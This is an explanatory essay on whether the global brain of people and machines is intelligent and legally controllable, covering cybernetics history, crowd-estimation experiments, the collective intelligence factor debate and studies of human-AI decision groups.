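# Whether networks of humans and machines form a collective intelligence that law can govern

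## What the question asks and where it came from

The global brain is the hypothesis that humanity and its information technology form one distributed, intelligent system. Most of its supporters add that nobody controls this system, and some writers conclude that no legislature, court or engineer could hold it to limits that people have chosen. The system is a network of people, organisations and computers, connected so that the output of some becomes the input of others. The historian of technology George Dyson uses a small network of this kind, a live traffic map, to argue that control can appear without a controller.

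A firm that wants to map road traffic in real time could put sensors along every road. Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, describes a cheaper way, which is to give drivers the map in exchange for having their cars report their speed and location. In practice the reports come largely from the phones inside the cars. When the phones on a stretch of motorway all slow down, the software colours that stretch red and suggests another road. As some drivers switch, the other road fills, the phones there report lower speeds, and the map changes again. Once enough drivers use the map, their responses to it make up a good part of the traffic it shows, so the map begins to direct traffic as well as describe it. Dyson wrote that "No one is at the controls" when he made the same point a few weeks earlier in *Childhood's End* (2019).

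That is true in the sense that nobody decides how many cars go down a given street on a Tuesday morning. But people could still change the traffic pattern. A firm owns the servers, and its engineers chose what the software should minimise. They could change that choice tomorrow, say by no longer sending through traffic past a school, and the city could close the street.

Dyson finds the same drift from describing to directing in older and larger systems. In 1958 the United States needed a map of all commercial flights, updated in real time, so that its air defence network, SAGE, could pick out hostile aircraft. SAGE led to Sabre, the first integrated system for booking airline seats. Sabre began as a record of which seats were free, but Dyson says that it and its successors came to control where and when airliners flew. He thinks that search engines have since gone from describing knowledge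 to directing it, and that social networks have done the same with friendship. These last two claims are much harder to test than the claim about traffic, because meaning can't be measured the way speed can.

### Intelligence and control

The claim that a collective intelligence has escaped the law joins two questions that are better kept apart. One is about intelligence: whether a network, taken as a whole, solves problems well enough and widely enough to deserve the word. The other is about control: whether law and technical controls can keep the network within chosen limits. (A technical control is a limit built into hardware, software or protocol, such as a cap on how many messages an account can send in an hour. It works without a legal decision in each case.)

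Writers on the global brain often answer both questions at once. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, by the Belgian cybernetician Francis Heylighen, defines the global brain as the emerging intelligent network of all people, computers and communication links. The definition also states that no person, organisation or computer controls it. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore accepts its claim about control without seeing an argument for it.

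An argument is necessary because deciding whether a network is intelligent does not settle whether law can control it. A large engineering firm can design an aircraft that none of its employees could design alone, so there is a fair case for calling the firm as a whole intelligent. Yet the firm is created under law, and governments tax it, inspect its products and can dissolve it. An influenza epidemic has no intelligence, and governments struggle to contain one. Intelligence may still make control harder, since a system that solves problems may treat a rule as another problem and find a way around it, as firms do with taxes. That is a reason to examine particular controls, but it does not show that all of them fail.

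### What the internet consists of

The internet is the largest network of this kind, and its physical parts have known locations and owners. Glass fibres under streets and across sea beds carry data as pulses of light, and mobile masts and home routers cover the last stretch to the user. Data centres, warehouses full of computers, store most of what people look up and run most of the software they use online. They used an estimated 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, roughly what France uses in a year. UNCTAD (2024), the United Nations' trade and development body, cited a projection that this figure would double by 2026.

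Protocols, shared rules for formatting data and passing it on, turn these parts into one network. Under the Internet Protocol, a computer cuts a message into packets, labels each with the numerical address of its destination and sends them to a router, which passes them to a neighbour nearer that address. No router stores the whole route. The operators of tens of thousands of separate networks (telephone companies, universities, cloud firms, government departments) tell one another which addresses they can reach, and when a cable breaks the routers send packets another way. Heylighen's FAQ gives this rerouting as the reason the internet suits a global brain better than a centralised service such as France's old Minitel. A few bodies settle matters that need a single answer. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the main protocols, and ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California,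 coordinates the directory that turns names into addresses, but neither runs the network.

Most users deal instead with platforms, such as search engines, shops and social networks, on which one firm sets the rules for millions or billions of people. Each platform has an owner, an address and a bank account. People who say that nobody controls the internet are usually thinking of the packets, and they are more or less right about those.

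ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. There were just over 1 billion users in 2005, and the share of people online passed a quarter in 2009 and half in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por primera vez el 75 %* (2026), a newspaper report on the agency's statistics. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. The 2 billion people still offline, about a quarter of the world's population, are for now missing from the brain that, in the FAQ's words, consists of "all people on this planet".

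Counts of machines are rougher. ITU's *The number of mobile broadband subscriptions is approaching the level of mobile-cellular subscriptions* (2024) gives 9.1 billion mobile subscriptions, more than there are people. The agency's 2026 figures show that 16 per cent of people aged 10 and over own no mobile phone, so many others evidently hold more than one subscription. UNCTAD puts the "Internet of things" (meters, cameras, cars and other objects that exchange data without anyone typing) at 16 billion devices in 2023 and projects 39 billion in 2029. Ericsson, which makes network equipment and so has an interest in the market, counts 22.3 billion such connections in 2025. None of these totals separates a thermometer that reports once an hour from a computer that places orders on a stock exchange, so they are a poor guide to how much the machines do.

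### The governor

Automatic control is much older than computer networks. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a centrifugal governor. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage pulls the steam valve partly shut. Less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. When it slows too far, the balls drop and the valve opens. Nobody has to stand at the valve, and the device contains no description of how a steam engine works. But a governor that corrects too strongly or too late makes the engine surge and sag. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out mathematically when this happens.

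The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had Maxwell's paper in mind when, in the 1940s, he chose the name "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took it from the Greek *kybernetes*, a steersman. Latin borrowed the word as *gubernator*, the source of the English "governor" and "government". This shared origin is useful because an official or an institution can do what Watt's device does. A police force that measures the speed of cars and fines drivers who go too fast is a governor in the same sense as the spinning balls, though it acts more slowly.

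Unlike Watt's engine, the traffic map has only part of what a governor needs. It provides feedback, because it measures speeds and changes what drivers do. But nobody has set a limit for the traffic as a whole, such as a maximum number of cars an hour through a village. The flow on the roads simply results from each driver wanting a short trip. A council would supply the missing part if it set such a maximum and required the firm to route drivers accordingly. Dyson doubts that governors of this kind can keep up with large networks. He bases this doubt on a theorem by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby about how many responses a governor needs.

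### From the World Brain to Brussels

The comparison of society with a living body goes back at least to Aristotle, but for a long time it did not include a brain. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer, whose *Principles of Sociology* appeared between 1876 and 1896, listed the similarities at length: societies grow, their parts specialise, and the parts come to depend on one another. He did not extend the comparison to the mind. In an animal, he wrote, consciousness is concentrated in a small part of the whole, whereas in a society it is spread through all the members. Heylighen quotes this passage in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, in a history of the idea that is unusually frank about its weak points for one written by a leading advocate.

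In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a World Brain, a permanent encyclopaedia with a large staff who would keep an index of human knowledge up to date for anyone to consult. He hoped that common understanding would lead to common purpose and eventually to peace. Three years earlier, the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet had imagined readers calling up any passage on a screen from their armchairs. These were plans for institutions. A World Brain would have had a budget and a director, and a government could have closed it. Wikipedia probably comes nearest to what Wells wanted, but Heylighen, who counted over 3 million articles in its English version by 2010, still judges it far from an active, autonomous brain.

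The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that complexity and consciousness rise together in evolution as the connections between parts multiply. He expected the "noosphere", the worldwide web of thought and communication, to end in a kind of super-consciousness. This collective mind would have no director, but he gave no mechanism for how it would work. By 1947 he was writing that economic and psychic ties made it less possible every day to act or think except collectively. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955.

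The physicist Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain" in the early 1980s, and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress compared the number of people on Earth with the number of neurons in a brain. They argued that a brain has about 10 billion neurons and the Earth will soon have almost 10 billion people, so a new level of organisation should emerge once people communicate fast enough. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and points out that the accepted number of neurons is closer to 100 billion. The argument also doesn't explain how the new level would emerge, so correcting the number would not help much.

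Wiener looked at the same developments with alarm. Dyson dates Wiener's warnings about control systems beyond human control to 1949. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener extended them to organisations, arguing that an army, a corporation or a government bureau that uses people as cogs is also a machine, with flesh and blood for parts. In a 1960 article he added that a machine may finish acting before people have the information they need to intervene, so they should be sure in advance that its purpose is the one they want. Critics of slow legislation make nearly the same complaint today. According to Dyson, the early warnings lost their force because the first stored-program computers needed direct supervision by programmers, and whoever wrote the instructions seemed to be safely in charge.

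The biologist Gregory Stock continued the hopeful line of thought in his popular book *Metaman* (1993), which described technology as binding people into a global superorganism. Like Spencer, Stock argued by analogy, comparing the growth of railways and communication networks with that of arteries and nerves. Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, had offered something closer to a theory. He used the term "metasystem transition" for the appearance of a new level of control over previously independent units, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. Heylighen joined Turchin's Principia Cybernetica Project in 1990, and in 1996 he and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which attracted most of the people then working on the idea. The group held its first workshop in 2001, and in 2012 a Global Brain Institute opened at the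 Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Heylighen's university.

Heylighen addressed a problem that the others had passed over. Evolution seldom turns selfish units into a cooperating whole, because free riders benefit from the efforts of the rest, and he concedes that humanity is not yet a superorganism. With the social scientist Donald T. Campbell, he proposed that shared culture can hold free riders in check, since a majority tends to press its rules on a lone dissenter. He also draws on the Australian writer John Stewart, who argues that even a warlord who seizes a community to exploit it ends up protecting it, because rivals push aside the rulers of failing communities. Heylighen counts police, courts and markets among the things that make a large collective possible. His account therefore fits poorly with the view that a global brain has outgrown the law, since it treats law as one of the things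 that could allow a global brain to form.

He and his student Johan Bollen also designed a way for the web to learn. They borrowed the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they become active in close succession. If a reader opens two web pages within a short interval, the software strengthens the link between them or creates a new one, and it hides links that stay below a minimum weight. This is easy on one server, but across many servers, according to the FAQ, the owners would have to agree on a protocol. The alternative is a huge central database of everyone's browsing, like those that search engines keep, which fits poorly with the idea of a distributed brain. Commercial recommendation systems have mostly taken that alternative. As a result, much of what the web has learned from its users is stored in databases that particular firms own,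 and regulators can identify and contact those firms.

### Why AI agents have revived the question

For most of this history, the computers on the network stored, sorted and passed on what people had produced. The FAQ mentioned "software agents", but their job was to learn a user's tastes and fetch documents. Today, an AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. It can write and run programs, buy things, and send messages to which other agents respond. A driver who sees a red line on the traffic map still decides whether to take the detour, and she may refuse because she knows a better road or dislikes the detour. A self-driving car that takes its route straight from the map removes that decision.

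So the reassurance that weakened Wiener's warnings is now less convincing. Dyson wrote in 2019 that people retain control as long as computers require human programmers, and he already saw machines supplying instructions to other machines. He expected people to lose control through analog computing, meaning systems whose behaviour depends on the pattern of their connections and not on code. AI agents run on ordinary digital hardware, so his prediction was wrong in that respect. But nobody writes, line by line, the rules by which an agent's model chooses its next action. Training sets them as numerical weights on a very large number of connections, which is close to what Dyson had in mind.

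The people who ask the question have also changed. Wells and Teilhard hoped to unite humanity. Those who ask it now include AI safety researchers, who want to know whether a population of agents can do harm that no agent would do alone, and lawyers, who have to find someone to hold responsible for that harm.

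## When a group counts as intelligent

People use "collective intelligence" to mean at least three different things. When a crowd at a fair guesses the weight of an ox, the middle guess can be closer than an expert's, and finding it takes only a simple calculation. An aircraft maker splits a design among people who each understand one part, and needs a way to fit the parts together. And some teams seem to do well at whatever they take on, while others with equally clever members don't. Such teams, if they exist, have something closer to what psychologists mean by intelligence in a person, which is an ability that carries over from one task to the next.

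The argument for a global brain depends on this general ability, since a network that is good at only one thing is more like a tool than a brain. But researchers disagree about this ability far more than about crowds and averages.

### Averaging guesses

The benefit of averaging follows from an exact identity. Take any set of guesses at a number. The squared error of the average guess equals the mean squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which is the mean squared distance of the guesses from their own average:

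(average guess − truth)² = mean of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

Each person's error is the difference between her guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over everyone, the cross term vanishes because differences above and below the group's average cancel out. The average squared individual error therefore equals the variance of the guesses plus the group's squared error. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call this the diversity prediction theorem.

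Suppose four people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, first alone and then after talking to one another.

| | Guesses | Average | Group's squared error | Members' mean squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70, 90, 130, 150 | 110 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| After talking | 105, 115, 125, 135 | 120 | 400 | 525 | 125 |

Since variance is never negative, the group's squared error can't exceed the mean squared error of its members. The group can still do worse than its best member. After the conversation, the person who says 105 is off by 5 and the group is off by 20. The identity also doesn't limit how large an error the members can share, and adding a thousand people with the same bias won't reduce that error.

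In the example, talking makes the members more accurate but the group less accurate. If the four people stay in the same order, three of them end up closer to the truth than they started. But their average moves from 110 to 120, perhaps because the person who guessed 150 was the most persuasive. The group becomes less accurate because of that shift, and agreement alone would not have had this effect. If everyone had moved halfway towards 110, the variance would have dropped to 250 and the members' mean squared error to 350, while the group's error would have stayed at 100.

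### When people see each other's answers

Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve, each student alone in a cubicle, and asked six questions that the students could estimate but were unlikely to know, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs per answer for getting close. The students learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on two more, and saw everyone's answers on the other two. They could not talk to each other and earned nothing for agreeing.

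The plain average did badly even on the first guesses, before the students had seen anyone else's. The true number of murders was 198, but the average first guess was 838 because a few students guessed far too high. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of very large ones. It came to 174. Across all six questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases, but on the logarithmic scale the figure was 77.1 per cent. The crowd was accurate only with a suitable averaging method, which the researchers chose when they already knew the true answers.

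When students saw other people's answers, the variance of their guesses fell sharply. The group's error fell only slightly, mostly where students saw the plain average, which was too high and pulled their low guesses upwards. By the identity, a lower variance with almost the same group error means that the individuals' guesses became more accurate on average. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, wrongly cites the experiment as evidence that social influence raises collective error. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes another experiment, which measured individual improvement directly. People in groups of six guessed proportions, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a scale of 100 after they saw the others' answers, and to 9.8 after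 another round.

The harm in the Zurich experiment fell on anyone who might have relied on the group for advice. A government that consults twelve experts looks at the range of their answers as well as the middle, and a narrow range looks like certainty. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve guesses and scored how close the truth lay to the middle of them, from 0 if it was outside the range to 6 if it was in the very middle. Groups that saw each other's answers scored about one point lower than groups that didn't. The students' confidence in their own answers rose compared with the control condition, although they had not become more accurate as a group.

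Other experiments have produced conflicting results about whether influence helps or hurts. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and concluded that the answer depends on both how concentrated influence is among a few members and how the first guesses are spread around the truth. In the example above, a persuasive member who starts at 150 pulls the average away from 100, whereas an equally persuasive one who starts at 90 would have brought it closer.

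Much of what people pass on through networks has no right answer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied such a case, using music, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The software randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could observe eight runs of the same market.

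In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently, and unpopular songs took a smaller share. The worlds also differed from one another in which songs became popular, more than random halves of the independent group did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent listeners. Songs that were good by this measure seldom did badly in the eight worlds, and bad ones seldom did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

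The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run the songs appeared in a random grid, and in the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both inequality and unpredictability increased. The researchers attributed this to a stronger social signal, though people may also click on whatever is at the top of a list regardless of how it got there. In either case, a small change to a web page made the crowd's choices a worse guide to what its members would have liked on their own.

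### Dividing the work

Averaging requires people to answer the same question, but specialists answer different ones. An aircraft maker cannot average an engineer's estimate of the load on a wing with a lawyer's reading of the noise rules, so it has to make their work fit together.

A firm of specialists also fails differently from a crowd of guessers. One absurd guess among a thousand moderate ones barely moves the median, but one faulty part can bring down an aircraft. The firm therefore depends on inspections, standards and managers in a way the crowd does not, and much of what the law requires of such firms concerns these.

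Adding people to a group helps only up to a point. Hemmatian and colleagues' summary of the research reports that each new member brings ideas and effort, but the gain shrinks and can turn into a loss because coordination takes more time and each person feels less accountable. They report the same pattern for diversity. A group whose members approach problems differently can beat a group of individually stronger people who think alike, until the friction from their differences outweighs the benefit.

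A firm can divide labour very well and still be good at only one kind of task. The best aircraft maker in the world might run a terrible hospital. So excellent division of labour doesn't show that a group has a general ability. Showing that requires a different kind of test.

### The c factor

In individuals, the test for intelligence is whether people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman documented this pattern in 1904. The opposite pattern was possible, since people who spend time practising chess have less time for arithmetic. Psychologists measure the tendency by using factor analysis to estimate a single hidden score for each person that accounts for as much of the variation across all the tests as possible. On ordinary intelligence tests this score, called *g*, accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation, and any further score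 accounts for much less.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, applied the same method to groups. They defined a group's collective intelligence, or *c*, as its general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. Forty groups of three people spent up to five hours brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgments, planning a shopping trip and typing text together. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups and the second for 18. (If the five tasks had nothing to do with each other, each factor would account for about 20 per cent, give or take some chance variation.)

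Each group then played draughts against a computer. The correlation between a group's *c* score and its performance was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero in a sample of forty groups. In a second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in scores. The final task was to design a building under strict rules. Individual intelligence predicted the results of people who did this alone (0.33). For groups, *c* predicted the result, but the members' average intelligence did not predict it significantly.

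Woolley and colleagues also found that group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict a group's score. Scores were higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower in groups that shared speaking turns less evenly (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Nobody in these studies made a group take turns to see whether its score would rise, so the correlations don't show that it would. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people score near the maximum on the eyes test, which makes it poor at telling them apart.

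*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence for *c*, pooling 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor and reported that this factor predicts performance on tasks outside the test. How the members worked together predicted *c* best, ahead of their individual skill and the make-up of the group. Woolley and several of her regular collaborators co-wrote the paper.

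### Three objections

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that no single general factor explains much of how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. Credé thinks that several separate things, such as leadership, communication and decision-making skill, determine how a team does, according to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017). Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, and the pooled analysis of 2021 used nearly three times as many groups as Credé and Howardson had.

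Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), who belong to neither camp, point out in *g versus c* that Credé and Howardson looked only at the test tasks and not at whether *c* predicts anything afterwards. In eight samples with 857 groups it did, with a correlation of 0.26, or about 7 per cent of the variation. They also found that the common factor explains on average about 30 per cent of the variation in each task, well under the 50 per cent that some statisticians want. But when 85 people took an established individual intelligence test, the same calculation also gave 30 per cent, so anyone who rejects *c* on this ground should doubt *g* too.

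The psychologists Bates and Gupta accept that there is a common factor but argue that it only reflects the members' own intelligence. In their studies, the average IQ of a group's members accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores, a figure cited in *High-performing teams*. If they are right, a group is smart because its members are, and a separate concept of collective intelligence is unnecessary.

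By contrast, Rowe and colleagues found that across five samples members' average IQ correlated only 0.19 with *c*, and 0.06 with how groups did on a separate task afterwards. But the correlation with *c* was 0.10 in studies by Woolley and her associates and 0.32 in independent studies. Earlier pooled analyses, which used ordinary measures of group performance, found a correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and results. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta gave their groups tasks that closely resemble individual IQ tests, like filling in missing letters, where one clever member can supply the answer. When a group plans a shopping trip under a budget, members can more easily hinder one another.

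Barlow and Dennis, who study information systems, raised the objection that bears most directly on the internet. They had 86 groups work together using a text-based online tool and found no general factor. Scores on the three main tasks were slightly negatively correlated. They argue in LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better* that Woolley and colleagues had measured how well people work face to face, and that this skill does not carry over to other media.

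On the other side, an experiment in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that the first factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in groups that met in person and 41 per cent in groups that could only exchange text. Rowe and colleagues add that Barlow and Dennis used tasks of unproven reliability, such as choosing between candidates for a college place, and tasks that measure nothing consistently will not correlate with anything. This criticism seems fair, but if the factor appears only with suitable tasks, somebody has to say in advance which tasks are suitable. Otherwise, defenders of *c* could dismiss contrary results by calling the tasks unsuitable.

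The replication record is the most worrying part. Rowe and colleagues collected 19 samples, 12 of them from Woolley and her associates. Every attempt by Woolley's team to reproduce the *c* factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. This need not mean anyone did anything wrong. The original team may be better at running a delicate procedure, and about 80 per cent of the studies had too few groups to detect the effects reliably. Still, other laboratories should be able to find a property as basic as general intelligence.

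The original researchers have also refined their view. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the 22 pooled studies and found that a layered model fits them best, with collective memory, attention and reasoning as separate components of collective intelligence. This moves them partway towards Credé's position. It is a reasonable guess that groups which do well at one short intellectual task do somewhat better than average at the next, since 163 of the 171 correlations that Rowe and colleagues tabulated were positive, though mostly small. It is still unclear whether a group contributes anything beyond its members' own abilities.

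### Who is connected to whom

In the experiments so far, either everyone saw the others' work or nobody did. On a real network, most people see the work of a few others, and who sees whose work affects how well the group solves problems.

Researchers often picture a problem as a landscape in which every possible solution is a spot and better solutions lie higher. An easy problem has one smooth hill, so every step upwards leads towards the top. A hard problem has many peaks of different heights, and a person who only climbs will probably get stuck on a low one.

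Suppose twelve people search such a landscape and can copy anyone whose position they can see. If all twelve see each other, the other eleven soon join the first person to find a decent peak. This is ideal if the landscape has a single hill, but a mistake if it has many peaks, because nobody is left to look elsewhere. If the twelve instead sit in a ring and each sees only the two people beside them, news of the peak spreads one seat per round in each direction and takes six rounds to reach the far side. Meanwhile, the others keep searching and may find a higher one. Mason and colleagues tested this with groups of people in 2008. Hemmatian and colleagues report that, in that study, densely linked groups did best on smooth landscapes, while sparser, slower networks did better as the landscapes became more rugged.

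A related experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016) used problems in which the best innovations combine separate lines of work. Partly connected groups found more of these innovations than fully connected ones. Members of a fully connected group tend to all take up whichever line is ahead and never develop the other, which they would later need for the combination.

These results are less settled than they may sound. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran a long series of web experiments with groups of 16 and found that fast networks beat slow ones even on a problem designed to favour the slow ones. How people copy may matter as much as whom they can see. Hemmatian and colleagues cite work by Barkoczi and Galesic in which groups did best when the copying rule offset the network's speed. A fast network worked well if members followed the majority, which takes time to form, and badly if they all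 rushed to copy whoever was ahead. Networks that start sparse and grow denser can also outperform any fixed pattern of links, because people first explore separately and then pool what they have found.

### From small groups to billions

The averaging identity is the only result in this section that holds for a group of any size, because it is arithmetic. With billions of people, the practical difficulty is getting guesses that are independent enough to be worth averaging. Social networks and shops show their users download counts, ratings and rankings, much as the music website did. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than in their experiment. But nobody on the internet sees everyone else. *A normative theory of luck* describes how a crowd can be foolish locally and wise globally when popularity reinforces itself only within separate parts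 of a network, so that errors in one part don't spread to the rest.

The research on *c* doesn't extend to the whole internet. The groups had two to six members, and most worked together for an hour or two. Nobody knows what equal turn-taking would mean among six billion people. More fundamentally, factor analysis compares many groups. Researchers could use it to see whether cities, firms or online communities that do well at one task do well at others, but there is only one internet. The music experiment has the same limit, because it needed eight parallel worlds to show how much of a song's success was luck, and the real market runs only once. Anyone who calls the whole internet intelligent therefore needs a different kind of argument.

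The small groups do provide evidence against the assumption, shared by Russell and Mayer-Kress, that more connection makes a group more intelligent. In the laboratory, faster and fuller communication sometimes helped and sometimes left groups overconfident or stuck on a mediocre solution. The result often depended on details that the experimenters chose, and that platform owners also choose, such as whether people saw each other's answers before giving their own or how a page sorted a list.

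## What happens when machines join the group

A doctor who reads a scan with a program's suggestion beside it belongs to a mixed group, one in which both humans and machines contribute judgments or actions. Such a group can look impressive or useless depending on what researchers compare it with. In one experiment, people sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, and others identified birds in photographs. Some of them saw an AI system's prediction before they chose. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the shares of correct answers:

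| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people were 14 points more accurate with the AI system's help than without it, but the system alone would have been another 4 points more accurate. The bird task was the only one in which people and machine together did better than either alone.

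Vaccaro and colleagues say that a human–AI combination shows "human augmentation" when it outperforms people alone, and "human–AI synergy" when it outperforms both people alone and the AI alone. Anyone who claims that humans and machines together form a higher intelligence has to show synergy, because augmentation can occur even when the people add nothing and just pass on some of the machine's better answers.

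### Better than people, worse than the best

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people and AI systems separately and together. The experiments measured different things, so the analysis expressed each difference in average performance in standard deviations of the scores, a measure called Hedges' *g*. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The analysis is now mostly of historical interest because few of the systems tested were generative models like those behind today's chatbots.

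That shortfall is the average of two opposite results. Where people were better than the machine, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but where the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the machine's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that this explains the pattern. People who are good at recognising birds can also tell when the machine has got one wrong, but people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one overrule the machine with little basis for doing so.

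In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI only, pooling 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found nearly the same thing. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten also measured how the AI did alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether people added anything to what the AI could do alone.

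Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments had fixed such a division in advance. Usually both did the whole task and the person then picked an answer, so these experiments may be a poor test of what mixed groups can do. However, the link between dividing the work and better results is only a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the newest models. If those models are better than people at more tasks, the 2024 pattern suggests that human review will lower average accuracy more often. There can still be good reasons to keep human review, for instance where a person catches a rare fatal mistake.

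Neither analysis settles how a person with a chatbot compares with a group of people. That person may do better than they would alone but still do worse than three colleagues working together.

### Keeping the judgments apart

Advice works badly when people can't tell good advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an alternative to advice, in which a person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

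On a yes-or-no question this amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine. If each person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where the machine is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the machine and the tiebreaker are right. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 80 per cent, the vote is right 82.6 per cent of the time, more often than either alone. With the hotel-review figures of 55 and 73 per cent, the vote is right only 66 per cent of the time, less often than the machine alone. No voting rule of this kind can make up for people who are close to guessing.

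Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether a defendant would be arrested again. They used a computer to simulate every possible pair of people, so nobody used the rule on a real case. The rule beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

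When a correct machine contradicted people's judgment, they took its advice only 34 per cent of the time. A tiebreaker who had not heard the advice reached the machine's correct answer in 71 per cent of such disputes. But when the machine was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, while people who had already reached the right answer rejected wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. Across all the cases the machine got wrong, using a tiebreaker was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice. Using a tiebreaker was still more accurate overall because the machine was right in 77 per cent of cases. A hospital that cares most about the machine's worst mistakes might reasonably choose advice instead.

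The strongest evidence that a mixed group can beat both a group of people and a group of machines comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The physicians had supplied 40,762 answers, many of them ranked lists of possible diseases. The researchers asked five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) to each give the five most probable diagnoses for the same cases.

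People refer to the same disease in different ways, so software first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then earned points from every list it appeared on, with one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted these points by how accurate each model, or the physicians collectively, had been on a separate set of cases. The diagnosis with the most points topped the group's list.

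Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models combined outperformed 85 per cent of physicians. Yet adding even one physician to a model improved its results. Mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models also improved the group's results.

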